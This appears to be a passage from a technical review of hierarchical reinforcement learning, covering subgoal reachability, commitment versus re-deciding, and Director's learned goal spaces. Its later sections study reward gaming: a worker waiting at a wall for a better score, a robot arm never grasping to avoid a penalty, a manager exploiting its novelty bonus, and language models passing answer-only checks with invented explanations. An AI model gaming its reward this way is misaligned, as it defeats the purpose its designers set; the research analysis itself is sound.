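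A poor result can come from a bad subgoal or from a worker that failed to reach a good one, and the manager can't distinguish the two. Kreidieh and colleagues give this as their reason for inter-level cooperation, in which the manager is also trained to increase the worker's subgoal return.

In the apple-gathering task from the previous section, giving the subgoal return a small weight raised that return without noticeably changing the task score, so a higher subgoal return did not guarantee a higher task score. Weights above the best setting did not raise the subgoal return much further.

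Luo and colleagues make both layers responsible for misses. Their system, BrHPO, measures reachability as

the final distance to the subgoal ÷ the initial distance to the subgoal

The worker loses reward in proportion to its final distance from the subgoal divided by its starting distance. Starting 10 metres away and stopping 3 metres away gives a ratio of 0.3. Starting 5 metres away and stopping 2 metres away gives 0.4, which is worse even though the worker ends up closer. The manager's Q-values still depend only on task reward, but a separate penalty steers the manager away from subgoals with high ratios.

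Removing either penalty reduced performance in Ant Maze and Ant Push. Removing the manager's penalty reduced it more, which suggests that choosing suitable subgoals mattered more than giving the worker an extra incentive to reach them. But when the manager's penalty was too heavy, the manager explored less, much like Levy's overcautious managers.

In Ant Maze, BrHPO succeeded about 90 per cent of the time whether the manager chose a subgoal every 5, 10, 20 or 50 steps. The test for success was generous, since the robot only had to finish within 5 units of the target. Luo and colleagues plot robot paths that follow the subgoals closely, but they don't report the average ratio.

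They also prove a limit on how much worse the learned layers can be than the best possible ones. The limit gets tighter as the ratio falls, but it is too loose to guarantee much in practice. With γ = 0.99 and c = 10, it is more than 70,000 times the largest single-step reward even with a perfect ratio of zero, while the agent's whole return can't exceed 100 times that reward.

### Preferring predictable results

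*S3* penalises the manager for subgoals with unpredictable results. A neural network learns to predict where the worker might land from each state and subgoal, as a probability distribution made up of several bell curves. It can therefore represent separate outcomes, such as getting through a doorway or getting stuck in front of it, without averaging them. The penalty is proportional to the distribution's total variance, which includes both the spread within each bell curve and the distance between the curves.

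Suppose a worker sent through a narrow doorway ends up at 4 metres half the time and gets stuck at 0 the other half. The variance of its final position is at least 4. If the same worker always gets within about half a metre of a hallway junction, the variance there is about 0.25, so the variance penalty favours the junction. The manager's reward includes the change in this penalty from one decision to the next. These changes largely cancel out over an episode, so the task reward still determines which policy is best.

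The table shows success rates after five million steps, averaged over five runs.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 0.374 | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| Ant Push | 0.186 | 0.134 | 0.180 |
| Ant Maze | 0.827 | 0.790 | 0.832 |

The method helped most in Ant Fall, where the robot has to push a block into a gap and walk across it, and a small error can ruin the attempt. The difference in Ant Push means little, because HRAC's mean success rate and standard error there are both 0.180. That can only happen if one run succeeded about 90 per cent of the time and the other four never did.

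A worker can be predictable without reaching its subgoals. One that always stops two metres short has a variance close to zero, so the penalty doesn't discourage the manager from setting that subgoal. Plots from Ant Push show the landing states moving closer to the subgoal during training and away from the area where the robot would jam the block, but *S3* doesn't report how often the worker reaches its subgoals.

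Another plot from Ant Push shows that the robot's route can be hard to predict from the manager's subgoals alone. Over 50 test runs, the subgoals criss-crossed the area around the block, while the robot kept to a narrow arc on the left and reached the target. *S3* attributes the scatter to the manager repeatedly switching to safer targets.

### Ending the episode at the first miss

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, argue that hindsight relabeling helps workers but harms managers. If every place along a failed route counts as a subgoal the manager intended, the manager never learns to avoid the subgoal that failed. It keeps making ineffective choices, and credit for eventual success is spread over too many of them.

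In this system, the manager can choose any point on the map as a subgoal. A search program plans a series of waypoints to it, and the worker follows them. If the worker arrives, the manager keeps the task reward and chooses again. If it doesn't, the system records a return of zero for the manager and ends the episode. It also stores a second record in which the subgoal is the last waypoint the worker reached, so the manager also learns how far it could safely have sent the worker.

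This is harsher than the rule that made Levy's managers too cautious, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that it risks the same problem. To counter it, they use a separate exploration policy, mostly early in training, that chooses equally often among the final goal, the manager's preferred subgoal and rarely visited areas. In a maze where the robot had to collect two keys before going to the exit, the trained agent needed only three manager decisions. A version with ordinary hindsight for the manager learned nothing. Hwang and colleagues don't report how often the worker reached its subgoals.

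A hierarchy can fall far short of the best result even when its worker reaches every goal the manager sets. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs an example with two equally good exits. The worker can reliably reach whichever exit the manager names, but needs half the episode to do so. Another route leads to one of the exits at random in two steps. In a 100-step episode, the best policy earns nearly 100 by taking the random route, while the hierarchy earns 50 because the manager has to name one exit and cannot set "either exit" as the goal.

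### A fixed list of achievable subgoals

*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) tested what a manager adds when good subgoals are already available. Its agents play a text-based crafting game, gathering materials and combining them into a requested item. The manager chooses which items the inventory should contain, such as eight birch planks, and the worker issues the commands to get them.

The researchers took fixed lists of subgoals from successful example runs, so a perfect worker could have completed every one. Given these lists, the trained worker made the requested item only 24 per cent of the time. It succeeded 58 per cent of the time with a manager that had learned to choose the same kind of subgoal, and 56 per cent of the time in the standard version of the system, which gets its initial subgoals from a program written by a language model.

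The worker failed most often when earlier mistakes had left it with an unusual inventory. A fixed list can't adapt to that, but the manager observes the current inventory and can choose something easier. The manager's gain over the list could therefore come from learning what this worker can do, from choosing again after a mistake, or from both. Its success rate rose steadily during training, so learning accounted for at least part of the gain.

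Small improvements in the worker also compound across subgoals. If a task needs five subgoals and the worker completes each independently with probability 0.9, it finishes the task 59 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent at 0.95. Lu and colleagues found the same accelerating gains in task success when they paired the manager with workers from different stages of training.

They then replaced some of the item names in the subgoals with wrong ones, using the same replacements in training and testing. With a quarter of the names replaced, the worker completed 29 per cent of its subgoals and the agent finished 9 per cent of its tasks, compared with 28 per cent for an agent with no subgoals. With every name replaced, the worker completed 5 per cent of its subgoals and the agent finished 2 per cent of its tasks.

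Since the replacements never changed, the two layers could in principle have learned to use them as a code, much as HIRO's manager can ask for 5 to get 3. But HIRO's worker gets more reward for each step towards a target, even one it will never reach, so an impossible subgoal can still steer it. SCOPE's worker first imitates example runs labelled with their subgoals, then trains by trial and error, learning only from attempts that complete the subgoal. When the manager trains by trial and error, an uncompleted subgoal leaves the inventory unchanged. During this kind of training, an impossible subgoal therefore gives the worker nothing to learn from and the manager no progress.

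## Two experiments on how long a subgoal should bind

HIRO's manager sets a new subgoal every c steps. Hierarchical Actor-Critic's manager sets a new one only when the worker reaches the current subgoal or uses up its attempts. If something unexpected happens before then, the worker continues towards a subgoal that may no longer make sense.

When the agent observes the whole state, a flat policy that decides at every step can already be optimal. Holding a subgoal for longer can therefore help only indirectly, for example by speeding up learning or reducing computation.

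### When to drop an option early

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved that an agent does at least as well if it drops an option when choosing again has a higher value. At each step, the agent compares Q(s, o), the value of running option o to its end, with V(s), the value of choosing again, and drops the option if Q(s, o) is lower.

To prove this, suppose the agent follows the new rule for one option only and then runs every later option to its end. If the rule never applies, nothing changes. If it does apply, the agent exchanges Q(s, o) for the larger V(s), so the average return can't fall. The same argument covers the next option, and repeating it indefinitely gives an agent that always follows the rule. No repetition lowers the return, and if the agent has any chance of reaching a state where the rule applies, its average return goes up.

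In one example, an agent crosses a map using seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark. Running every option to its end takes 600 steps. With the interruption rule, the agent cuts the corners and takes 474. The best possible route takes 425, so interruption removes almost three quarters of the extra steps. In another, the agent moves a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2, using one option that stops at 1 and another that stops at 2. Without interruption it brakes almost to a standstill halfway and takes over 200 steps, compared with 121 with interruption.

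This theorem, like the semi-Markov theorem in the first section, requires fixed options. It also assumes that the agent knows their true values, but during training it has only estimates. Frequent switching can make learned options shrink to a single step, as happened with the option-critic. Klissarov and colleagues describe a compromise in which the agent considers switching only every k steps.

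An agent that chooses again at every step can still benefit from options. Sutton and colleagues point out that planning with multi-step options may find good values much faster, and the agent can then use those values to choose at every step. A long commitment might therefore be useful during training but not afterwards.

### What the hierarchy contributed in four robot tasks

In 2019, Nachum and colleagues investigated why hierarchical agents could learn tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. They used the simulated four-legged robot and two tasks from the previous section, AntMaze (a U-shaped corridor) and AntPush. They also used AntBlock and AntBlockMaze, in which the robot pushes a small block to a target.

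Nachum and colleagues experimented mainly with HIRO, the best of the three hierarchical methods they compared. Its horizon c sets both the exploration horizon, which is how long the manager holds each subgoal while the robot gathers experience, and the training horizon, which is how many steps the manager's update treats as one decision. They varied the two separately, starting from the usual value of 10 for both. They also trained the worker as if its subgoal never changed, so that the choice of horizon would not affect what it learned.

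The training horizon mattered most in AntMaze and AntPush, where the agent needed a value above 1 to solve the task properly. Raising it further did not consistently improve results. The exploration horizon made no difference in AntMaze, but longer values tended to help in the other three tasks. Even so, agents that changed their subgoal at every step often made some progress, unlike the flat agents.

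Nachum and colleagues then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. It chose its own joint forces at every step, but 30 per cent of its training data came from the hierarchical agent's experience. They also tried giving it multi-step rewards, where each update uses several observed rewards instead of one, so information about a distant reward reaches earlier steps faster.

With three-step rewards, which worked best, the shadow agent learned from the hierarchy's experience without a manager and matched the hierarchy in every task except AntMaze, where it did slightly worse. A flat agent that used multi-step rewards but learned only from its own experience made almost no progress. The hierarchy therefore helped mainly by exploring.

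Holding a direction helps exploration because random moves otherwise tend to cancel out. A robot that takes 100 one-metre steps, each in a new random direction, typically ends up about 10 metres from its starting point. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it typically ends up about 32 metres away.

Nachum and colleagues designed two ways for flat agents to explore like this:

- **Explore & Exploit** has one policy that learns from the task reward and another that learns to reach random goals. At regular intervals the program picks one of them to act, with a 20 per cent chance of picking the goal-reaching policy.
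- **Switching Ensemble** has five policies that all learn from the task reward, and the program switches between them at random.

Explore & Exploit performed about as well as the hierarchy in every task except AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble did so in every task except AntPush. Both nearly always did better when each policy kept control for more than one step.

Explore & Exploit has no manager and pursues random goals for several steps at a time, which was usually enough to succeed in these tasks. A hierarchical agent's success in them is therefore weak evidence that its manager chose good subgoals. But the study covered only a few tasks and designs, and it did not test whether a trained worker would help with new tasks.

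### Commitment during and after training

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, treat commitment to a subtask during training and after training as separate choices. In what they call semi-Markov execution, the agent runs each subtask, which can be an option or the pursuit of a subgoal, to its end before the manager chooses again. In Markov execution, the manager chooses again at every step.

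Committing to a subtask until it ends can cause two kinds of loss. The execution loss is what a trained agent loses by running each subtask to its end instead of re-deciding at every step. The training loss arises because the manager learned which subtasks are best to run to the end, and an agent that re-decides might do better with other choices.

Liu and Jing illustrate both losses with a corridor around a rectangular obstacle. The agent starts on the bottom edge, four steps from the left corner and one from the right. Its target is the top-left corner, which is 12 steps away by the left route and 14 by the right. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the manager's subgoals are cells five steps away.

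Each bottom corner has a shortcut that works half the time. The left one moves the agent two cells up the left side, and the right one moves it to the top-right corner, five steps from the target. The table shows the average returns.

| | Run subgoals to the end | Re-decide at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Manager trained to run subgoals to the end | −12 | −11 |
| Manager trained to re-decide | −14 | −8 |

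- **−12:** The manager sends the agent left, with a first subgoal one cell above the corner. If the shortcut carries the agent past this cell, the worker turns back, so the trip takes 12 steps with or without the shortcut.
- **−11:** The same manager now sets a new subgoal as soon as the shortcut works. The trip takes ten steps with the shortcut and 12 without it.
- **−8:** This manager sends the agent right and reaches the corner in one step. If the shortcut fails, the agent steps out of the corner and back in to try again. Retries take two steps on average, and the last stretch takes five.
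- **−14:** The same manager has to run its subgoals to the end. When the shortcut carries the agent to the top-right corner, the worker walks four cells back down to its old subgoal. The trip takes 14 steps either way.

The usual arrangement, in which the agent runs its subgoals to the end both in training and afterwards, is four steps worse than the best one. Running subgoals to the end in training accounts for three of these steps, and doing so after training accounts for the other.

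The subgoals of the agent with the best return are misleading as destinations. After a failed attempt at the right-hand shortcut, the manager sets a subgoal five steps up the right side. One step later it sets one near the opposite bottom corner, to get the agent back to the shortcut. The worker follows each subgoal for one step and reaches neither. Re-deciding therefore gives the manager finer control, but makes it harder to predict from the subgoals where the agent will end up.

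### Options with random slips and jumps

Liu and Jing measured both losses using option-critic agents in the four-rooms grid. In one version, a move sometimes slips to a random neighbouring cell. In another, the agent can also jump to a random cell anywhere in the grid. The agents normally ran each option until its learned ending. To measure the execution loss, Liu and Jing also tested the same agents when they chose again at every step.

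They also tried two ways of training a manager to re-decide:

- **One-stage training:** The agent still runs options to their ends while it gathers experience. But the manager's Q(s, o) moves towards r + γ max Q(s′, o′), as if the manager could choose again after every step.
- **Two-stage training:** The whole agent trains as usual for 500 episodes. The options then stop changing, and the manager continues to learn while re-deciding at every step.

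The table shows the average number of steps to the goal when the probability of a slip or jump is one third. In every results column except the first, the agents re-decide during testing.

| Version | Standard, run to the end | Standard, re-decide | One-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 | 34.0 |
| Slips, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 | 18.0 |
| Jumps, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 | 104.9 |
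| Jumps, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 | 69.6 |

Across all 12 combinations of version, probability and number of options, re-deciding shortened the standard agents' trips by 6 to 28 per cent. One-stage training cut the remaining steps by another 10 to 61 per cent. In the version with jumps, this second reduction grew as jumps became more common. With four options, it rose from 18.6 steps at a jump probability of one sixth to 48.5 at one half.

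The drop from 41.8 to 16.5 steps may exaggerate the typical gain. The standard agents' results had a standard deviation of 35.1 steps, so a few very slow agents could account for much of the average. One-stage training also changes the values the options learn from, so the improvement doesn't come from the manager alone. Two-stage training keeps the options fixed while the manager adapts, and its gains were usually smaller.

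Liu and Jing used a different option-based method and found less benefit in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. They trained the same saved agents further, with and without re-deciding. Re-deciding raised the average return by 0.5 per cent with two options and 7.4 per cent with eight, but the spread between runs was several times larger than either gain.

### The same worker with more frequent subgoals

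Liu and Jing left Hierarchical Actor-Critic's training unchanged and compared the two ways of running the trained agents. The table shows percentage success rates, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | Run subgoals to the end | Re-decide at every step |
|---|---|---|
| AntReacher with random jumps | 49.1 | 72.1 |
| AntReacher | 91.7 | 94.0 |
| UR5 robot arm | 73.1 | 76.3 |
| AntFourrooms | 69.1 | 71.3 |

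In AntReacher, a four-legged robot walks to a random target. In the version with jumps, every ten steps it has a 10 per cent chance of being moved somewhere else on the map. The jumps happened only in testing, so the agents could not learn to cope with them. In one run, a jump at step 10 left the robot almost motionless until step 23, because it kept its old subgoal. Liu and Jing suggest that the worker could not act effectively after such a large change in position. When the manager could replace the subgoal, it promptly set one within reach.

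The gains in the other tasks were only two or three percentage points. For the robot arm and AntFourrooms, they were smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

The 23-point gain is also good evidence that the worker depends on its subgoals. Both versions used the same trained manager and worker and differed only in the timing of the subgoals. If the worker had ignored its subgoals, changing them more often could not have made such a difference.

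This method doesn't transfer directly to managers like HIRO's, whose subgoals last a fixed number of steps. Such a manager learns the value of a subgoal with all c steps left, but not of one with only three left. Liu and Jing propose including the elapsed time in the subgoal. They also warn that re-deciding could make other algorithms perform worse, especially if the manager's policy is still far from optimal.

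### Re-deciding from the start of training

Liu and Jing also trained option-critic agents that reconsidered their choice of option at every step from the start of training. These did worse than agents that began by running each option to its end. One reason is exploration, since an option that loses control after one step can't take the agent far. Another is that if the manager switches from option A to option B halfway, A learns from experience that includes actions B chose.

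In Liu and Jing's study of the option-critic, forcing a new choice at every step did little or no harm with four or eight options, probably because each option ended after one step and was trained accordingly. Here, the manager interrupted options that were still trained as if they would continue.

In *When to Re-Plan*, Chadha (2026) found a similar pattern in a neural network that solves visual puzzles. A slow module gives a fast module a direction for its internal calculations, much as FuN's manager does for its worker. When the slow module set a new direction at every step, the training loss (a measure of error) was 1.674, worse than the 1.640 for a network with no subgoals. Holding each direction for three steps reduced the loss to 1.544, and holding it for longer, up to eight steps, kept the loss below 1.6.

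This evidence is fairly weak. When Chadha repeated the three-step version five times, the average loss was 1.595 and the worst was 1.662, higher than the loss without subgoals. The study measured error on the training puzzles, so it also doesn't show how well the network would solve new ones.

### Why deeper hierarchies can be different

Liu and Jing prove that re-deciding at every step is at least as good as running subtasks to their ends, under two main conditions. The manager's policy must be optimal for the way it was trained. The hierarchy must also be compatible, meaning that it has only two levels or that every choice available to a lower level is also available to the top one.

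They give a counterexample for deeper hierarchies that break the compatibility condition. In these hierarchies, middle managers may have rewards of their own. Suppose a top manager can choose between middle managers A and B. A has already started a subtask, and continuing it is now worth 10 to the top manager. If A chose again, it would pick a different subtask that is better for its own reward but worth only 6 to the top manager. B's choice would be worth 7. If the top manager chooses again, the value therefore falls from 10 to 7, because the top manager cannot request the original subtask directly.

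Dayan and Hinton's maze also violates the compatibility condition, because the top manager can choose a quarter of the maze but not a block or a single step. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the maze, although re-deciding might still help.

### Control between decisions, and its cost

Committing to a subgoal for a long time constrains the manager as well as the worker. With a horizon of ten steps, the manager can respond to new events at only one step in ten, and the worker handles everything in between. If the manager instead chooses a subgoal at every step, it can influence every action, as long as the worker's actions depend on the subgoal. In the two-level systems that Liu and Jing tested, there was little performance reason to keep the slower rate after training.

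But neither their experiments nor those of Nachum and colleagues account for the computation needed to run the manager. A large manager network that takes longer to run than one of the worker's time steps may be unable to choose a new subgoal at every step. The deliberation cost of Harb and colleagues is one way to account for this computation in training.

*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) measured how the frequency of replanning affected a block-pushing controller's success and how much planning it did. The controller succeeded in an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step and 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. It succeeded in about 17 more tasks when it replanned at every step than when it replanned every four steps, but it made 3.8 times as many plans per step. Some of the extra successes may have been lucky, because a task counted as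 a success even if the block did not stay in place.

Constant replanning can also make a robot hesitant, according to the survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026). It recommends measuring reaction delay, wasted actions and computation along with the success rate. It also suggests varying how long the robot commits to a plan, so that a robot arm could follow a plan for longer while moving through empty space but would check again sooner when it touches something, is uncertain or is about to do something irreversible.

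## Director, and how a worker can score well on a subgoal without serving its purpose

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues (2022), presented Director, whose manager sets target states in a space that the system learns from camera images. HIRO's managers instead set subgoals in coordinates that a designer had chosen, such as a robot's position. Unlike the worker in FeUdal Networks, Director's worker receives no task reward, so it learns about the task only through its subgoals. What it learns therefore depends heavily on the formula that scores how well it meets them.

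### A manager that picks target states

Director has four learned parts, which all train at the same time:

- **The world model** compresses what the agent has seen so far into a state, a vector of 1,024 numbers. It also learns to predict later states and rewards, so the manager and worker can practise on imagined sequences.
- **The goal autoencoder** turns a state into a short code, and turns a code back into an approximate state. A code has eight symbols with eight possible values each, which allows about 16.8 million codes.
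- **The manager** picks a new code every K = 8 steps, where K is the horizon. The autoencoder turns the code into a full state, which becomes the worker's goal.
- **The worker** sees the current state and the goal, and chooses an action at every step.

The codes make the manager's choice easier. When Hafner and colleagues let the manager choose all 1,024 numbers directly, the agent did surprisingly well in some environments but failed where rewards were rarer.

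The worker's only reward is the similarity between its new state and its goal. The manager receives the task reward plus a smaller bonus for novelty. This bonus is the autoencoder's error when it compresses and rebuilds the state the agent has reached. Since the autoencoder trains on past experience, unfamiliar states produce larger errors. Without an incentive like this, the worker might keep returning to the states it had practised most.

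HIRO had to relabel old experience because its worker kept changing. Director does not need to, because both layers learn from sequences that the current manager and worker generate inside the world model.

### Results in mazes and games

In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged robot had to find an object in a 3D maze, using its joint readings and a camera on its body. It earned reward only while touching the object. Director learned to reach the object reliably in all four mazes. Dreamer, a non-hierarchical agent with a similar world model, succeeded only in the smallest. Plan2Explore, a non-hierarchical agent with a novelty bonus, often flipped the robot over.

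In another test, the agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order and received no reward until it completed the sequence. Director solved every version, from three pads to six. Plan2Explore did well with three but failed completely with six.

Exploration accounts for much of the advantage in the maze, as it did in the 2019 robot experiments by Nachum and colleagues. Director could not learn the maze unless the manager received the novelty bonus. Also giving the bonus to the worker made results worse because the leg movements became too chaotic.

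Director also learned a wide range of standard tasks, including Atari games, with a worker that received no task reward. When the worker received some task reward too, Director matched Dreamer overall. Its success without that reward is better evidence of the manager's influence than FeUdal Networks' game scores, because only the manager could have steered the worker towards behaviour that suited the task. But this success doesn't show how closely the worker matched the manager's goals.

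### What the goals looked like

The world model can turn a goal back into an image, so Hafner and colleagues could see the goals the manager set. In one maze, the goals showed first a purple wall in the middle, then the reward object, and then the brown wall behind the object. Heading for the brown wall took the robot onto the object. In Crafter, a survival game, the goals showed higher counts of wood and stone in the inventory display. In Pong, they showed a higher score on the scoreboard. In a game that teleports the player after each success, they showed the teleport animation.

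The last three kinds of goal are signs of success. They work because, in these games, the worker can produce the sign only by succeeding. The Pong scoreboard, for example, changes only when someone wins a point. If the worker could also change the display directly, it would earn the same subgoal reward without winning a point.

In a game about collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, the worker never fully matched some of its goals, which showed the right balloons against wall textures it could not reproduce. It reached the balloons anyway, and Hafner and colleagues conclude that it had learned to focus on the achievable parts of its goals.

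That helped here because the part the worker could achieve was also the useful part. But the similarity formula doesn't distinguish the parts of a goal that the manager needs from the rest. If the balloons had been hard to reach and the wall textures easy to match, the same tendency would have led the worker to match the walls.

These images come from selected episodes, so they don't show how often the worker reached its goals. A goal can also include a speed, which a still image doesn't show.

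### Example 1: a tiny step with a perfect score

Suppose a worker starts at (0, 0) and its goal is (1, 0). The table compares three ways of scoring where it ends up.

| End point | Plain cosine | Minus squared distance | Director's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0) | 1 | −0.98 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

The plain cosine compares only directions, as FeUdal Networks' subgoal reward does. A move of 0.01 in the right direction therefore scores as much as a move of 1. A worker that stayed near the zero point of the space could meet any goal by shifting slightly towards it. Hafner and colleagues avoided the plain cosine for this reason. Their measure is

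(g · s) ÷ m²

where g is the goal, s is the state the worker has reached, and m is the length of the longer of the two vectors. This equals the cosine multiplied by the shorter length divided by the longer one, so only an exact match scores 1.

The measure still depends on the choice of origin. If the worker is at (10, 0) and its goal is (11, 0), it scores 0.91 by standing still, and reaching the goal adds only 0.09. A high average similarity is therefore weak evidence that the worker has moved towards its goals.

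A formula's flaws on paper don't predict how well the agent will perform. Hafner and colleagues also tried the plain product g · s, which gives the first three end points scores of 0.01, 1 and 2 and so rewards overshooting. Director performed well with it, but did substantially worse with the negative of the ordinary distance, which doesn't reward overshooting. They suspect that products help because the manager can set part of a goal to zero, and the worker can then ignore that part. A distance formula would still penalize the worker for any nonzero value there.

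*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compared cosine and squared distance as scores for planning in learned spaces, using 421 matched goal settings. The choice made no difference to the planning range for four of the five image encoders, but squared distance shortened it for the fifth. Neither score estimates whether the agent can reach the target.

### Example 2: waiting at a wall

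A worker starts at (0, 0) with a goal at (3, 0). At each step it can move one unit up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. A wall blocks movement between x = 2 and x = 3 for every y from −1 to 1. After each step, the worker's reward is minus its straight-line distance from the goal.

It could walk to (2, 0) and wait there, one unit from the goal. Or it could go round the wall, through (2, 2) and (3, 2), and reach the goal in seven steps. The table shows its distance from the goal after each step.

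| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the wall | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the detour | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detour carries a penalty of about 9.65 over seven or eight steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 8 over seven steps and 9 over eight, so it is the better choice in both cases. Over nine steps, the penalty for waiting rises to 10 and the detour becomes the better choice.

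With fewer than seven steps, the worker could not have reached the goal, so its failure would be due to lack of time. With seven or eight, it had time to arrive but earned more by waiting, which is subgoal gaming. This doesn't require any error in training, because the worker has found the best policy for its reward.

A different reward would prevent it. If the worker received −1 for every step that ended away from the goal and 0 otherwise, the detour would score −6 over eight steps and waiting would score −8. Rewarding the reduction in distance at each step would also work, because these rewards add up to the total reduction, which is 3 for the detour and 2 for waiting. But the worker would still have to discover the detour, which first takes it further from the goal.

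Director's worker gets a new goal every eight steps in each imagined sequence, but it also learns to estimate the similarity reward it would earn after those steps if the goal stayed the same. In this example, a worker that predicted the distance penalty would continue indefinitely would take the detour with any discount factor above about 0.8, and Director uses 0.99.

*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) changes the formula for the worker's distance reward. The system records which states the robot has moved between, learns which ones are closely connected, and adds a term to the reward that is larger when the worker's state and its subgoal are well connected. This improved both HIRO and HRAC in simulated robot tasks, though training took about twice as long. The manager also received a reward for choosing well-connected subgoals, so the change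 to the worker's reward may account for only part of the gain.

### When different states look alike

In a learned space, the worker can also fail to serve a goal's purpose because the representation obscures that purpose. Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is 10 and represents the robot's surroundings, and the second is 1 if the robot holds a key and 0 if it doesn't. The manager's goal is for the robot to hold the key.

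If the autoencoder gives (10, 0) and (10, 1) the same code, it can decode that code into only one state. If both are equally common, decoding to (10, 0.5) minimizes the average squared error. With that state as the goal, the worker scores slightly higher on Director's measure without the key (0.998) than with it (0.995), and the manager cannot set a goal that specifies having the key.

Separate codes would only partly solve this. With a goal of (10, 1), the worker scores 1 with the key and 0.990 without it. Fetching the key therefore adds only about 0.01 to the score, and a slight mismatch elsewhere could outweigh that gain.

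The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models. An evaluator that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess with an invented explanation.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, measured how little a learned distance can depend on what matters for the task. Their agent had to reach a point in one of two rooms joined by a doorway. A search program, rather than a trained worker, tried out action sequences in a world model and preferred those that ended closest to the goal, by squared distance in the learned space.

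On distant goals, the agent succeeded in only 7.0 per cent of runs. It ended in the wrong room in 45.3 per cent and at the wall in another 10.3 per cent. The learned state encoded the agent's position almost perfectly, but position made up only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of the squared distance. In a related test, using only the position part of the distance raised success from 1.7 to 90.8 per cent.

In a separate study of the same environment, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) compared distances in the learned space with true distances on the map. The learned distance stopped rising at a true distance of about 80 units and fell beyond about 120, so it could reward the agent for moving away from the goal. In 26 of 37 failed runs, the agent finished further from the goal than it started.

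Singh then changed only the score. Scoring by straight-line distance between positions decoded from the learned state raised success on distant goals from 26 to 88 per cent. Scoring by an estimate of travel time, learned from the number of steps between pairs of recorded images, raised it to 98 per cent. For equal distances on the map, this estimate was about 24 per cent higher for points on opposite sides of the wall than for points on the same side, while the original score was 4 per cent lower. The failures therefore came partly from ignoring the wall, but more from the distorted distance.

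The travel-time estimate did worse with another set of trained weights, reaching 34 per cent against 70 per cent for decoded position. Its errors grew when it scored imagined states instead of real ones. Both studies mainly concern one simple environment, but similar distortions may occur in hierarchical agents. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that goals that are close together in a world model's learned space can be far apart in practice.

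### How much task reward can a learned goal space lose?

In *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) proved a limit on this loss. They compared the best manager that can only set goals with an ideal manager that can choose any behaviour for the next c steps.

For each state and each c-step behaviour, one looks for a goal that makes the worker produce much the same results. The proof measures the mismatch by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two behaviours give to any outcome. It is 0 if the results are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Let ε be an upper limit on this mismatch, averaged over the c steps with extra weight on the last one, for every state and behaviour. The value lost from any starting state is then at most

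2γ Rₘₐₓ ε ÷ [(1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ)]

where Rₘₐₓ is the largest size of a single-step reward. If some goal reproduces the results of every behaviour exactly, ε is zero and the goal space costs nothing.

With γ = 0.99 and c = 10, the limit is about 2,070 × ε × Rₘₐₓ. The returns of two policies can differ by at most 200 × Rₘₐₓ, so the limit is informative only if ε is below about 0.097. With ε at 0.01, the loss is at most about a tenth of that maximum difference.

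Nachum and colleagues used this result to design a training method that learns a space in which a prediction from the current state and the next few actions lies close to the states that follow. The method also slightly changes the worker's reward. Except in simple tasks with a moving point, this was the only learned space they tried that came close to the performance of true map coordinates. The proof covers the worst case over all states and behaviours, while training can only average over experience, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the trained agents.

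The limit also assumes that the worker has fully optimized its reward and that the manager uses the worker as well as possible. For this limit, a goal is "an identifier to a low-level behavior", so the worker's response to (3, 0) in Example 2 would matter only if no other goal took it round the wall equally well. A small ε therefore limits the loss of task reward but does not ensure that the worker does what a goal appears to specify.

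### How much gaming have researchers observed?

A subgoal reward is a proxy for the manager's objective. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if a policy change that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that when the agent can follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward or if one of the two rewards is constant. Policies that game a subgoal reward therefore nearly always exist, but training may not find them.

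There is little direct evidence that trained workers learn to score well on a subgoal without serving its purpose. The closest example is a small, informal experiment in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and carry it to a target. The worker lost reward for the cube's distance from its subgoal, but only while it was holding the cube. It learned to approach the cube without ever closing its gripper, which avoided the penalty. Grasping was also hard to learn in this task, so the loophole may not fully explain the behavior.

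Clearer cases of reward exploitation involve other parts of a system or other kinds of reward. *DHP* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025) built on Director and kept its similarity reward for the worker. *DHP* also trained a separate manager to explore, rewarding it for reaching states that the system represented poorly. The manager found such states and then stayed near them, which produced poor training data. *DHP* solved this by rewarding unfamiliar stretches of a route instead. The manager had exploited its own bonus, and the worker may have followed every goal.

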